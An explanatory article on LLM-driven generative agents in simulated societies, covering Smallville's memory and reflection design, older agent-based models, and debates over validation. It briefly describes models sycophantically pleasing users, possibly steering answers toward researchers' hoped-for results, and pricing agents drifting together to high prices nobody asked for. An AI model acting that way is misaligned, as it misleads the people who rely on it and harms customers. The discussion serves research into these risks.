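# LLM-based generative agents in simulated societies: believable behaviour, norms and opinion change

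## What generative agents are and where they came from

Generative agents are software characters whose behaviour comes from a large language model (LLM), a program that predicts text. Each agent has a written description of who it is, a record of what has happened to it, and other agents to interact with. The software repeatedly prompts the model for what the character does or says next. Park, O'Brien and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Agents*, used the term for the twenty-five inhabitants of a simulated town and defined them as software that simulates "believable human behavior". Game designers want characters who can hold a conversation. Social scientists hope to use generative agents as stand-ins for people in experiments that would be slow, expensive or unethical to run on real people.

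When writers on the subject say that an agent "decides" or "remembers", they are using shorthand. Park and colleagues compare their agents to animated Disney characters, which look alive but have no agency of their own.

### How a language model plays a character

An LLM works on tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Given a sequence of tokens $w_1 \dots w_n$, the model assigns a probability $P(w_{n+1} \mid w_1 \dots w_n)$ to every token $w_{n+1}$ that could come next. To produce a whole speech, the software repeatedly draws one token from that distribution, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again on the longer text.

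The character comes from the opening text, not from the procedure. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) explain in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* that if this text announces a dialogue and describes one of the speakers, the most plausible continuation is the sort of thing a person of that description would say. The training text includes novels, screenplays, biographies and interview transcripts, so the model can draw on many characters.

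Shanahan and colleagues liken the result to improvised theatre rather than the performance of a studied part, and they illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A person answering the questions thinks of an object and sticks to it, whereas an LLM commits to no object and produces each answer to fit the earlier ones. If the user asks for the final reveal a second time, the LLM may name a different object that fits just as well. Likewise, a character is only as definite as the text so far makes it, and later conversation can extend or overwrite it. The game is easily fixed by having the program write the object down where the other player cannot see it. A generative agent's memory does roughly the same job for a whole biography.

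The persona prompt is the text that describes whom the model should play. It can be as short as a line of demographics (age, sex, income, party) or as long as a full interview transcript. Park and colleagues wrote one paragraph per agent. The paragraph for John Lin describes a pharmacy shopkeeper who loves to help people and lives with his wife Mei, a professor, and his son Eddy, a music student. It also says that he thinks his neighbour Sam Moore is kind, and that he knows of two other neighbours whom he has never met. The software splits this paragraph at the semicolons and stores each phrase as one of John's first memories. Such detail is also meant to help the model stay in character. *Role-Playing Agents Driven by Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that characters tend to slip in long dialogues, when the scene changes and when they have to make decisions, and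 that a prompt about speaking style is not enough to prevent this.

Most simulations run on models that have also had instruction tuning, further training that makes a model follow requests and behave helpfully and politely. Shanahan and colleagues note that companies want their chatbots to be friendly, helpful and polite, and that the tuning reduces toxic output but can also make a model less creative. An agent therefore brings some of this friendly, polite manner to whatever character it plays. Park and colleagues suspected instruction tuning when their agents' conversation sounded too formal, and Stanford HAI's *Computational Agents Exhibit Believable Humanlike Behavior* (2023), a news account of the project, mentions stiff speech even between close relatives. This is a small flaw in a game, but it could change the outcome of a simulation of a feud, or of a village where somebody has to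 punish a neighbour.

### Agent-based models before LLMs

Researchers were simulating societies decades before generative agents existed. In an agent-based model, a programmer writes rules for individuals, runs many of them together and looks for group patterns that the rules don't specify. In the economist Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of segregation, the individuals were dots on a grid with only a slight preference for neighbours of their own kind, yet the grid still ended up segregated. In *Growing Artificial Societies*, Epstein and Axtell (1996) built Sugarscape, a larger world with sugar scattered over it. Each agent goes to the spot with the most sugar within its range of vision and eats it. It burns sugar as it moves, and dies when it has none left. When they added seasons, the agents migrated, and when they added a second resource, spice, and allowed trade, a market appeared. MIT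 Technology Review reported that wealth ended up very unequally distributed in run after run, under many variations of the rules.

The political scientist Robert Axelrod modelled norms in 1986. *Appearances Can Be Deceiving* (Galan and Izquierdo, 2005) restates his model exactly. Twenty agents each get chances to cheat. An agent that cheats gains 3 points and each of the other nineteen loses 1, so the group loses 16 overall. Any agent that sees the offence may punish it, in which case the cheat loses 9 points and the punisher loses 2. Each agent has two traits: boldness, which sets how much risk of being seen it will accept, and vengefulness, the probability that it punishes. Every four rounds, high scorers leave extra copies of themselves and low scorers disappear. Since punishers lose points for a benefit that everyone shares, vengefulness tends to die out, boldness rises and the norm collapses.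 Axelrod then added a metanorm, under which agents also punish those who saw an offence and let it pass. He concluded that this could prevent cheating if the starting conditions were favourable enough.

Galan and Izquierdo rebuilt both models and ran them for far longer than the computers of 1986 allowed. The norm did collapse in the first model, as Axelrod had said. In the second, with Axelrod's own parameter values, the metanorm failed to prevent cheating most of the time in the long run, whatever the starting conditions. Small changes to the payoffs or to arbitrary assumptions could also reverse his results. Fragile results are therefore an old problem in this field, but Axelrod's rules fit on a page, so Galan and Izquierdo could rebuild his models and find out what went wrong.

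LLMs replaced such rules with text. The older agents passed abstract signals to one another and had no background knowledge of the world. In their textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) stress that LLM agents can gossip, persuade, negotiate and misunderstand each other in ordinary language, which researchers can read. They can also do things nobody scripted. Park and colleagues point out that a party in a conventional video game would require a programmer to script tens of characters by hand, whereas in their town they only had to tell one agent that she wanted to throw one.

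An LLM's background knowledge is also the main difficulty. Sugarscape's agents had no prior knowledge of migration, so their migration had to come from the rules and the landscape. When LLM agents arrive at a norm, they may have worked it out among themselves, or the model may have reproduced something from its training text. Van Duijn and colleagues describe the line between emergence and retrieval as thin, and watching the agents cannot establish which of the two produced a result.

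For this reason, some modellers keep some of the fixed rules of older agent-based models. *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models* (2026) describes a version of Schelling's model in which an LLM reads descriptions of an agent's neighbours and counts how many are similar and how many are different, while Schelling's original rule determines from those counts whether the agent is content. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) presents a simulation in which LLMs make only strategic choices, such as where to invest, and fixed rules run the market and the scoring.

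### The loop that the simulations share

However large the simulation, the same cycle runs underneath:

1. The software tells an agent what is going on around it.
2. It assembles a prompt from the persona, some of the agent's past and the new observation, and sends this to the model.
3. The model returns text, which contains an action or an utterance.
4. The software applies that text to the shared world, where other agents observe it, and their turn begins.

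*Large Language Models for Agent-Based Modelling* (2025) describes the arrangement from the modeller's side as two coupled programs, one sending requests and the other answering in natural language. The language model retains nothing between requests, so anything an agent "remembers" has to be in the prompt, and the software must select what to include.

Park and colleagues print the prompts behind one short conversation. At 4:56 in the afternoon, John Lin, who has come home early, sees his son Eddy out for a short walk. The software stores this as John's observation. It then searches John's memory for his relationship with Eddy and anything relevant to the walk, and the model summarises the results: Eddy is his son, has been working on a composition for a class, and likes to walk in the garden when he is thinking about music. The next prompt combines this summary with the observation, a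 description of John's character and the time of day, and ends with the question of whether John should react and how. The model's output is that he could ask Eddy about the composition.

The software then sends the model the same material with the question of what John would say. The model generates the line "Hey Eddy, how's the music composition project for your class coming along?" The software treats this remark as an event in Eddy's world and builds a prompt from Eddy's side, with his description, his memories of a caring father who takes an interest in his schoolwork, and the dialogue so far. Eddy replies that the project is going well and that his walks have helped to clear his head. The exchange continues this way until one agent ends it.

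John and Eddy are two sets of prompts to the same model, the version of ChatGPT available in early 2023. If they get on well or agree on a question, that may reflect the model's tendencies more than their interactions as father and son.

### Conventions, costly norms and opinions

A convention is a shared solution to a coordination problem, which each party wants to follow if the others do. The usual example, also given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007), is driving on the right in the United States. The philosopher David Lewis analysed conventions in 1969 with a simple game, which *Convention for One Thought* (2026) describes. Two players each choose A or B, and each receives 1 if the choices match and 0 if they differ. Once both play A, neither gains by switching alone, and the same holds for B. The payoffs give no reason to prefer either option. Eating and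 sleeping are not conventions, even though everyone does them, because human nature leaves no alternative that would work equally well.

A costly norm is a shared expectation that members of a group give up some private gain. Housemates who share a kitchen, for example, expect each other to wash up, though each would rather not. Groups usually enforce such norms through disapproval or punishment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) lists criticism, disapproving body language, gossip, ostracism and even violence among the means. A driver in Lewis's game has no wish to break the convention, whereas a housemate is often tempted to leave the washing up. Agents that settle on a common word for something have therefore not shown that they would follow a costly norm, such as limiting their catch from a shared lake.

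Neither is the same as a mere regularity in behaviour. Most people brush their teeth in the morning, and, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) observes, they would do so whatever they expected of others. The entry describes the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's account, in which people prefer to follow a social norm provided they expect others to follow it and believe that others think it ought to be followed. A norm can therefore exist even where nobody is seen to follow it. The anthropologist Colin Turnbull reported in 1972 that starving Ik hunters went out alone to avoid sharing their prey. Little sharing could be observed, but the hunters' secrecy makes sense only if they felt the norm. A log in which every simulated agent behaves alike is thus poor evidence of a norm. Better evidence would come from changing what the agents expect of one another and seeing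 whether their behaviour changes, or from checking whether they object to an offender.

An opinion is an evaluation for or against something, such as a plan to close the high street to cars. Opinion dynamics is the study of how the opinions in a group change as its members influence one another. What people say they favour and what they do can differ widely. According to the same encyclopedia entry, the sociologist Richard LaPiere found tolerant behaviour in America in 1934, even though anti-Chinese attitudes were widespread. A simulated agent's stated opinion is no more reliable than a person's as a guide to how it would act.

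### Believability and fidelity

Believability is how natural and in character an agent's behaviour looks to an observer. Fidelity is how closely the behaviour matches what researchers have measured in the people or groups the agents represent. Believability is the older aim and comes from games and animation, where designers wanted what Park and colleagues call an "illusion of life". Researchers can test believability by showing transcripts to judges. Testing fidelity also requires data from the real population.

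A simulation can be believable without matching how real societies behave, and vice versa. In the evaluation of *Social Simulacra* (2022), a technique for filling a planned online community with invented members, participants often could not tell the generated posts from real ones. This shows that the posts were believable, but not whether a real community under the same rules would have produced as many insults. Sugarscape's agents would not be mistaken for people, but its skewed distribution of wealth does resemble that of real economies. LLM agents can also be convincing individually but inaccurate as a group. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* cites a review in which most of the studies that measured variation among simulated people found less than in human populations. *Large Language Models for Agent-Based Modelling* accepts plausible narratives and imitated expert judgement as aids to checking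 a model, but still calls for comparison with independent data.

### From invented forums to a million agents

In August 2022, *Social Simulacra* used an LLM to generate thousands of distinct community members and their posts and replies, including antisocial ones, from a designer's description of the community's purpose, rules and typical members. In 2023 Park and colleagues gave agents lasting memory and placed them in a simulated town called Smallville. Sotopia, released later that year, tests agents' social intelligence by having them act out social situations. From 2024 researchers also built agents to represent particular living people.

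Meanwhile, the simulated populations grew. Van Duijn and colleagues trace the increase through Project Sid (2024), which ran up to 1,000 agents in the video game Minecraft, to AgentSociety (2025), which put more than 10,000 in a simulated city. OASIS, a 2024 simulator of X and Reddit, can hold up to a million agents, but at that size only some are active at any time and many of their actions don't involve a call to a language model.

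## Three views of what a simulated society can show

Researchers disagree about what simulated societies are evidence of. Some want to use generative agents as stand-ins for people (the stand-in view). Others hold that a plausible society is no evidence about people until someone has checked it against real people, and that LLMs make this checking harder (the validation view). Still others want to study LLM agents for their own sake, because such agents now interact outside the laboratory (the machine-society view). The same researcher may take different views of different simulations.

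### Agents as stand-ins for people

Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) make the fullest case for the stand-in view in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*. They want LLMs to generate data that social scientists could use as if it came from human subjects, and they insist that the data be accurate and verifiable. They start from the weaknesses of human data. People who decline a survey differ from those who answer, and those who answer tend to give answers that make them look good. Recruiting participants is expensive, which is hardest on researchers in poorer countries. Some experiments can't be done at all, such as setting off a bank run to see who panics, or finding out what would have happened under a policy that a government never adopted.

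An LLM might help because it is trained on trillions of words of human writing, much of which records what people did to one another and why. A model will better predict a tenant's reply to a landlord who has just doubled the rent if it has learned something about money, fear and anger as well as grammar. Anthis and colleagues therefore find it natural to expect good simulations of human behaviour, "at least that of reading and writing". They also suggest that minds and AI systems may come to resemble each other, because evolution and training both favour accurate and efficient models of the same world.

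The restriction to reading and writing is serious because training text contains what people say, especially online, and Anthis and colleagues acknowledge that this can differ from what people do. A model trained on American newspapers from LaPiere's time would probably have learned the anti-Chinese attitudes but missed the tolerant behaviour.

Some uses don't require much accuracy, though. In a pilot study, a researcher tries out a questionnaire to find confusing questions, or estimates how large an effect to expect, before paying any participants. In an exploratory study, the researcher looks for ideas worth testing. Mistakes here do relatively little harm because a study with real people follows, and Anthis and colleagues think that simulations are already good enough for both. They put the cost of simulating the data of a typical experiment in 2024 at tens of dollars, so a researcher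 could try many versions and test only the promising ones on people. Replicating a published study, or checking whether its result depends on arbitrary choices of method, would demand more accuracy. A complete study with no human participants would be hardest of all, especially one that nobody could run on humans, such as a trial of a national policy.

The builders of agents based on real people have similar hopes. Stanford HAI's *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents* (2025), a policy brief on that work, discusses "what if" questions, such as how the public would react to a new health message or an economic shock. It notes that hand-written rules make results easy to interpret but restrict the situations in which an agent can act. It also acknowledges that current designs "must cover some distance before their use is reliable".

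Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, set two conditions for trusting such agents. They must reproduce what individuals think and do, and they must not distort the population's statistics. Agents can meet the first condition fairly well and still fail the second as a population. Suppose sixty of a hundred villagers want to close the high street to cars. If all hundred agents say yes, they are right about sixty individuals, but the simulated village has no disagreement.

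### The obstacles that its supporters list

Anthis and colleagues name five obstacles and consider all of them tractable. One is lack of diversity. In their example game, two players each request between 11 and 20 points and receive that amount, plus 20 more if they request exactly one less than the other player. People's choices vary widely, but LLMs in a 2024 experiment nearly always requested 19 or 20.

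They use "bias" to mean inaccuracy about a particular group, which is different from prejudice. Most chief executives of large American companies are men, but a model trained to avoid stereotypes might make half of them women, which would make a simulation of business leadership less accurate. A simulation also has to preserve the prejudices of the people it represents. If the English have mistaken ideas about the French, simulated English people should have them too.

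Sycophancy, the tendency to please the user, comes from instruction tuning and can make simulated people too trusting and agreeable. Anthis and colleagues also raise the possibility that a model that can infer the result researchers hope for will steer its answers toward it. One of their suggestions is to ask the model to predict how people will respond, as an expert would, instead of asking it to play a person.

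The remaining two obstacles, alienness and poor generalisation, may be harder to remove. A model is alien if it matches human behaviour on the surface but produces it by a different process. On personality questionnaires, for instance, LLMs reproduce the broad patterns but do worse on individual items. Two processes that agree in familiar situations can diverge in unfamiliar ones, which is where researchers most need simulations. When they already have the human result, they need a simulation only as a test. Anthis and colleagues therefore recommend testing simulations on data that could not have been in the training text, and publishing the predictions before the human data come in.

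Park, Zou and colleagues add a list of statistical distortions found in agents given only a demographic profile. For example, the agents' attitudes correlate too strongly with one another and with their politics, and the agents respond too strongly to experimental treatments. In games played for money, they pursue profit more rationally than people do. Giving the agents interviews and survey answers partly corrected most of the distortions but did not reduce the excess rationality.

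Nearly all of this concerns people one at a time, as in a survey. Anthis and colleagues say they focus on isolated individuals partly because group simulations will probably depend on getting each individual right. That seems correct, but getting each individual right may not be enough. An agent that is slightly too agreeable gives slightly wrong survey answers. In a group, the error can grow because each agent also responds to others that are too agreeable.

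### Validation before evidence

In *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) reviewed 35 studies in which LLM agents interact to simulate human social behaviour. Their argument begins with a limitation of all agent-based models. If a model produces a pattern, its rules are sufficient to produce that pattern, but something else may produce it in the real world. In Schelling's model, a slight preference for similar neighbours was enough to produce segregation, but real American cities also had white flight and redlining, in which lenders withheld mortgages from Black neighbourhoods. We therefore can't determine which of these causes segregated a city just because its map looks like Schelling's grid.

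The modeller's freedom to adjust a model makes this worse. Larooij and Törnberg quote the mathematician John von Neumann's quip that "with four parameters I can fit an elephant", and that with a fifth he could make it wiggle its trunk. A curve with enough adjustable numbers will pass through any set of points, so a good fit is weak evidence of what generated them. In an earlier version of the review, *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025), they write that modellers can fit agent-based models to nearly any data.

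The modeller can adjust the persona prompts, the memory, the order in which agents speak and the choice of LLM. These settings matter more here than the LLM's billions of parameters, which training fixes before the simulation starts. A modeller who keeps adjusting the settings until the society looks right has fitted the simulation to the desired result by hand.

Bayes's theorem makes it possible to state exactly why a model that can generate any plausible pattern explains little. Let $M$ be the hypothesis that a certain mechanism, such as a feed that shows people posts they already agree with, causes polarisation in real social networks. Let $E$ be the appearance of polarisation when a modeller gives LLM agents such a feed. Then

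$$\frac{P(M \mid E)}{P(\neg M \mid E)} = \frac{P(E \mid M)}{P(E \mid \neg M)} \times \frac{P(M)}{P(\neg M)}$$

The last fraction is the odds on the hypothesis before the simulation, and the fraction before it is the strength of the evidence. Agents told to play partisans may well quarrel and form camps regardless of what causes polarisation in reality, because the partisans in their training text do so. In that case $E$ is about as likely whether $M$ is true or false, so the strength of the evidence is close to 1 and the odds barely change.

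According to Larooij and Törnberg, older modellers could deal with the problem either by tying the model closely to data or by making it so simple that anyone could follow how the pattern arose. Schelling's model was of the second kind, and people value it as a thought experiment rather than as a description of Chicago. Both approaches are difficult with LLM agents. The agents are hard to tie to data because nobody can trace why the model produced a given output, the same prompt can produce different outputs, and models often exaggerate the stereotypes of the groups they play. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025) makes a related point about older validation methods, some of which examine a model's structure as well as its results. An LLM agent's decision rule is contained in weights that nobody can interpret. With billions of these weights, the system is also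 too complex to serve as a thought experiment. Larooij and Törnberg conclude that simulations with LLM agents occupy an "ambiguous methodological space", without the clarity of a simple theory or the authority of good data.

Believable behaviour does not show that a simulation is valid. Larooij and Törnberg apply the standard of operational validity, which requires a model's output to be accurate enough for its purpose across the situations it is meant to cover. The check therefore has to fit the purpose. If a simulation is supposed to show how a feed algorithm affects users, the modeller should check what the agents share and whom they follow, rather than whether their posts sound real. Larooij and Törnberg also ask for evidence from real people and for results that hold over repeated runs.

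Few of the 35 studies came close. Fifteen relied entirely on subjective assessments by experts, paid online workers or an LLM judge, and most reported a single run. About half made some objective comparison with outside evidence, which Larooij and Törnberg count as an improvement on older agent-based models, but even these rarely tested the mechanism the simulation was meant to explain. One person classified all the studies. The search ended in March 2025, so the counts describe the field's first years. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) argues that even a realistic simulation's result may depend on incidental design choices, and that stronger claims require more thorough checks for this.

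Running the simulation many times is the obvious remedy, and Larooij and Törnberg work out what it would cost. A hundred agents who each interact ten times per step, over a hundred steps, require 100,000 calls to the model. At 100 tokens in and 100 out per call, and at OpenAI's lowest prices in June 2025, that comes to $5. Trying ten values each of two settings, with ten repetitions of every combination, takes 1,000 runs and $5,000. With a more capable model at $100 a run, the bill is $100,000. (The review says half a million, but its own figures give the lower sum.)

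Törnberg and Uitermark (2026) observe in *Social Physics in the Age of Generative AI* that the hope of finding laws of society like the laws of nature goes back to Auguste Comte, a founder of sociology, and that each new wave of computational methods revives it.

### Societies of machines

A population of LLM agents can be studied in its own right, even if it doesn't represent any group of people. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) proposes to treat societies of AI agents as "a distinct object of science" and to study the behaviour that arises within them. On this view, it isn't a flaw if the agents behave unlike people. The idea has a precedent in "machine behaviour", a field that Iyad Rahwan and colleagues outlined in 2019, drawing on the biologist Nikolaas Tinbergen's scheme for studying animals.

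The practical argument is that such populations already exist. Moltbook, a Reddit-style discussion site for AI agents only, opened in January 2026. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) reports that about 185,000 active agents wrote over 4 million posts and 19 million comments in the site's first eight months. This is imperfect evidence, because nobody can be sure how much of the activity had a person behind it. Elsewhere, agents increasingly work with one another on important tasks without a person in between. *A Criminology of Machines* (2025) argues that this creates risks of its own whether or not human-like AI ever arrives, because agents can learn from one another and coordinate in ways that are hard to predict.

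Tests of single agents would miss effects that arise only in groups. *From the Physics of Society to a Sociology of Artificial Agents* (2026) draws on the sociologist Émile Durkheim's notion of a social fact, a pattern in a group that no single member's behaviour explains. For example, if two shops each let an agent set their prices, each agent might pass every test on its own, yet the two might still drift together to a high price that neither owner asked for. *Generative AI collective behavior needs an interactionist paradigm* (2026) calls for a "sociology of machines" that would use experiments and interaction logs to spot harmful developments early and work out who is responsible for them.

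This view doesn't require agents to answer surveys as Americans do, vary as much as Americans do, or pass for human in conversation. *From the Physics of Society to a Sociology of Artificial Agents* claims only that the agents' interactions produce patterns researchers can measure, and expressly disclaims that they form societies "in the human sense". Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, likewise compare their agents with human groups only "where appropriate", and regard some of their findings as specific to LLMs.

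Researchers who say that a population of agents has a norm still need evidence of expectations or disapproval, not just uniform behaviour. *Generative AI collective behavior needs an interactionist paradigm* also proposes building on human sociology, but a theory about people will apply to LLM agents only if the agents respond as people do to whatever the theory relies on, such as reputation or the threat of exclusion. Where agents deal with people as well as with each other, a simulation of the whole system needs an accurate model of the people.

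The machine-society view also has a fidelity problem, because agents in an experiment have to resemble agents in use. John Lin, the pharmacy shopkeeper of the simulated town, is a poor guide to a purchasing agent that has a budget and tools but no family. Developers also replace their models often, so even a careful study may describe agents that are no longer in use.

### How each view answers the others

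Supporters of the stand-in view accept that only testing will settle whether simulations are accurate. They would add that human studies are a flawed standard, since many well-known findings about people have failed to replicate. Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models*, respond more directly to the objection that a pattern alone doesn't show what caused it. They build a simulated world in which the outcome could go either way, then add one sentence to every agent's profile, such as a dislike of being in the minority, and compare the result with a matched run without it. They repeat the comparison with other models and wordings, and read the logs to see whether the agents did what the explanation requires.

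The logs mattered because, in a simulation of how cooperation spreads, an added rule could change the agents' contributions in the first round, before any agent had seen what its partners did. Imitation could not have caused that change, even if the outcome moved as predicted. This kind of experiment tests an explanation in a way that could prove it wrong, as the argument from Bayes's theorem requires. But it tests only explanations of the simulated world, and Liu and colleagues say it doesn't replace evidence from people.

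Supporters of the machine-society view object that human resemblance is the wrong target. Supporters of the stand-in view can reply that researchers still have questions about voters and patients. For those questions, a peculiarity of LLMs is an error to correct. Anthis and colleagues do wonder, though, whether social science will one day have to turn from human behaviour to the behaviour of AI.

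One objection to putting validation first is that it demands a realism no model has ever achieved. Larooij and Törnberg answer that realism in general is "neither achievable nor desirable", and that they ask only for accuracy suited to the purpose. They also see a use for LLM agents in trying out ideas at an early stage, so they largely agree with Anthis and colleagues about pilot and exploratory work. Beyond such work, Anthis and colleagues expect better methods and models to overcome the obstacles, whereas Larooij and Törnberg consider validation a fundamental, unsolved problem.

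On the validation view, giving up the comparison with people does not remove every difficulty. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that LLM agents may have retrieved an apparent convention from their training data rather than developed it by interacting. This objection applies even if nobody claims that the agents resemble people, because it concerns whether their interaction produced the convention.

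Holders of the machine-society view have a good reply to the demand for human data. If the agents are themselves the population of interest, then a record of what they did is an observation of that population and can't misrepresent some other group of people. Data leakage is also less damaging to this view than to the stand-in view. If agents in use will fall back on something from their training text, people who rely on them need to know that, although researchers would be wrong to credit the result to the agents' interaction. Holders of the view can accept the complaint that none of this helps anyone understand human society, but they may not then present a result about LLM agents as a discovery about people.

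Much of the disagreement turns on questions that experiments can address:

- Does behaviour that observers find believable also match what people do?
- Can agents handle social situations, with their secrets and conflicting aims, as people do?
- When LLM agents come to share a convention, have they worked it out among themselves or taken it from their training text?
- Will agents keep a norm that costs them something, and act against those who break it?
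- Do agents change their opinions under social influence as people do?
- Do large simulated populations reproduce the patterns seen in real ones?
- Do the findings survive reasonable changes of wording, model and design?

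## Does believable behaviour mean accurate behaviour? The Smallville town

Smallville, the simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023, is the best-known test of whether generative agents are believable. It looks like a simple video game, with houses, shops, a café and a college for its twenty-five residents. The experiments there gave good evidence that agents become more believable when they can search their memories, draw conclusions from them and plan ahead. But nobody compared the town with real people living through the same two days, so there is almost no evidence that the agents behaved accurately.

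### How the agents remember

The software had to select what went into each prompt, because two days of experiences were more than the 2023 model could read at once. Summarising the experiences instead led to bland answers. When Park and colleagues gave the model a summary of all the experiences of Isabella Rodriguez, who works at the café, and asked what she was passionate about, she talked about event collaborations and cleanliness. Given a few well-chosen memories instead, she talked about making people feel welcome and about the Valentine's Day party she was planning.

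Each agent therefore has a memory stream, a list of plain English sentences stored with the time of their creation and of their last use. Most are observations of what the agent has done or seen: Isabella is setting out the pastries, Maria Lopez is studying for a chemistry test over coffee, the refrigerator is empty. To choose among them, the software gives every memory a score:

$$\text{score} = \alpha_{\text{recency}} \cdot \text{recency} + \alpha_{\text{importance}} \cdot \text{importance} + \alpha_{\text{relevance}} \cdot \text{relevance}$$

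Park and colleagues set all three weights to 1, so the score is a simple sum.

- Recency is $0.995^{h}$, where $h$ is the number of game hours since the software last retrieved the memory. Retrieving a memory makes it recent again.
- Importance is a rating from 1 to 10, which the language model assigns when the memory is stored. Cleaning a room got 2, and asking a crush out on a date got 8.
- Relevance compares the memory with a query, such as a question that someone has just asked the agent. The model turns each text into a vector, a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. Relevance is the cosine similarity of the two vectors, $\frac{\mathbf{m} \cdot \mathbf{q}}{\|\mathbf{m}\| \, \|\mathbf{q}\|}$, which is close to 1 when the texts are about similar things.

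These scores are on different scales, so the software rescales each one to make the lowest value in the stream 0 and the highest 1, using $x' = (x - x_{\min})/(x_{\max} - x_{\min})$. The memories with the highest totals go into the prompt until it is full.

Suppose a customer asks Isabella how the party preparations are going, and her stream holds only three memories. The memories and numbers here are invented.

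| Memory | Hours since last use | Importance | Relevance | Rescaled values | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maria agreed to help decorate | 2 | 6 | 0.8 | 0.963 + 0.714 + 1 | 2.68 |
| The refrigerator is empty | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 1 + 0 + 0 | 1.00 |
| Her sister called off her wedding | 30 | 8 | 0.5 | 0 + 1 + 0.5 | 1.50 |

The recency of the first memory is $0.995^2 \approx 0.990$. The three memories' recency values range from 0.860 to 0.995, so the rescaled value is $(0.990 - 0.860)/(0.995 - 0.860) \approx 0.963$. Maria's offer scores highest by a wide margin, and the cancelled wedding scores higher than the refrigerator despite being over a day older.

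As a side effect of rescaling, a memory's score depends on what else is in the stream. Thirty hours reduce the wedding's recency by only 14 per cent, but because it is the oldest of the three memories, its rescaled recency is zero. The exact rate of decay hardly matters over two days. The April 2023 preprint by Park and colleagues gives the decay factor as 0.99. In a stream that goes back 48 hours, a memory last used a day ago has a rescaled recency of 0.44 with that factor and 0.47 with 0.995.

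### Reflections and plans

Agents that relied on observations alone gave shallow answers. When Park and colleagues asked the agent Klaus Mueller, a sociology student, whom he would choose to spend an hour with, he picked his dormitory neighbour Wolfgang, the person he had interacted with most often, even though the two only ever saw each other in passing.

The remedy was a further type of memory, the reflection, which is a general conclusion that the model draws from an agent's experiences. The software adds up the importance ratings of the agent's latest observations and starts a round of reflection when the sum passes 150. Nineteen events with a rating of 8 are enough, whereas it takes seventy-six with a rating of 2. In practice the agents reflected two or three times a day, in four steps:

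1. The software shows the model the agent's 100 most recent memories and requests three high-level questions that they could answer, such as what Klaus is passionate about.
2. It retrieves memories relevant to each question, including earlier reflections.
3. It asks the model for five insights and for the numbers of the memories that support each one. An example is that Klaus is dedicated to his research on gentrification "(because of 1, 2, 8, 15)".
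4. It stores the insights in the memory stream with pointers to the evidence.

Reflections can build on other reflections, so they form a tree with observations at the bottom and more general conclusions higher up. Once Klaus had reflected on his own love of research and Maria's, he chose to spend the hour with her.

Agents also needed plans. Without them, the model chose actions that made sense at the time but not in sequence. Klaus, for example, ate lunch at noon, at 12:30 and at one o'clock. The software therefore gives the model a description of the agent and a summary of its previous day, and the model outlines the new day in five to eight parts. In one part, Eddy Lin, the music student, plans to work on his composition from one to five. The model then divides the outline into hours, and the hours into actions of 5 to 15 minutes, such as a snack at 4:00 and a short walk at 4:05. The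 software fills in these details only for the near future, since plans often change. It also stores plans in the memory stream, where the agent can retrieve them alongside its observations and reflections.

At each step of the game, the model receives the agent's new observations and decides whether the agent should continue with its plan or react. If the agent reacts, the software rewrites the plan from that moment. If the reaction involves another agent, the two have a conversation, like the one between Eddy and his father John about the composition.

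The software also has to turn sentences into movements. It stores the town as a tree of buildings, rooms and objects, and each agent has its own copy of the parts it has seen, which may be out of date. To decide where Eddy should take his walk, the model picks a building from those he knows, then an area within it, and continues until it reaches the garden of his house. If Isabella makes an espresso, the software prompts the model for the coffee machine's new state and changes it from "off" to "brewing coffee".

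Most of these prompts begin with a description of the agent. To produce it, the software regularly retrieves memories about the agent's core characteristics, occupation and feelings about recent progress, and has the model summarise them, rather than simply copying the paragraph that Park and colleagues wrote. An agent's experiences can therefore change how later prompts describe its character.

### The interview test

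At the end of a two-day run, Park and colleagues interviewed the agents using 25 questions, five each on self-knowledge, memory, plans, reactions to the unexpected and reflections. Some were simple checks, such as who was running for mayor, while others called for judgement, such as what to buy an acquaintance for her birthday.

Each question got five answers. One came from the full design, and three came from ablations, versions with parts of the memory switched off. A crowdworker, a person paid for small online tasks, wrote the fifth in the agent's voice after watching a replay of the agent's life and looking through its memory stream. A hundred raters then each watched a replay of one agent's life, with access to the same memory stream. For one question from each category, they ranked the five answers from most to least believable. Park and colleagues converted the rankings into ratings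 with TrueSkill, a system developed for ranking video game players.

| Source of the answers | TrueSkill rating |
|---|---|
| Full design | 29.89 |
| No reflections | 26.88 |
| No reflections or plans | 25.64 |
| Crowdworkers | 22.95 |
| No observations, reflections or plans | 21.21 |

All the differences were statistically significant except the one between the crowdworkers and the agents with no memory. The examples fit this ranking. Without reflections, Maria didn't know what Wolfgang might like for his birthday, though she had talked to him many times. With reflections, she suggested books or software for mathematical music composition.

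All the versions answered interview questions using memories from the same two days, which had been simulated with the full design. Park and colleagues chose this because separate simulations would have diverged and become hard to compare. They think it understates the differences between versions, since an agent without plans, for example, would have eaten lunch over and over. But the raters ranked only what agents said in interviews, so the test doesn't show how believably each version would have behaved over two days.

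### How large the effect was

Park and colleagues report that the full design beat the version without memory by $d = 8.16$, "or eight standard deviations". Cohen's $d$ is the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual scores, and psychologists conventionally call 0.8 a large effect. The reported figure is not an ordinary effect size; an ordinary $d$ of 8 would be extraordinary.

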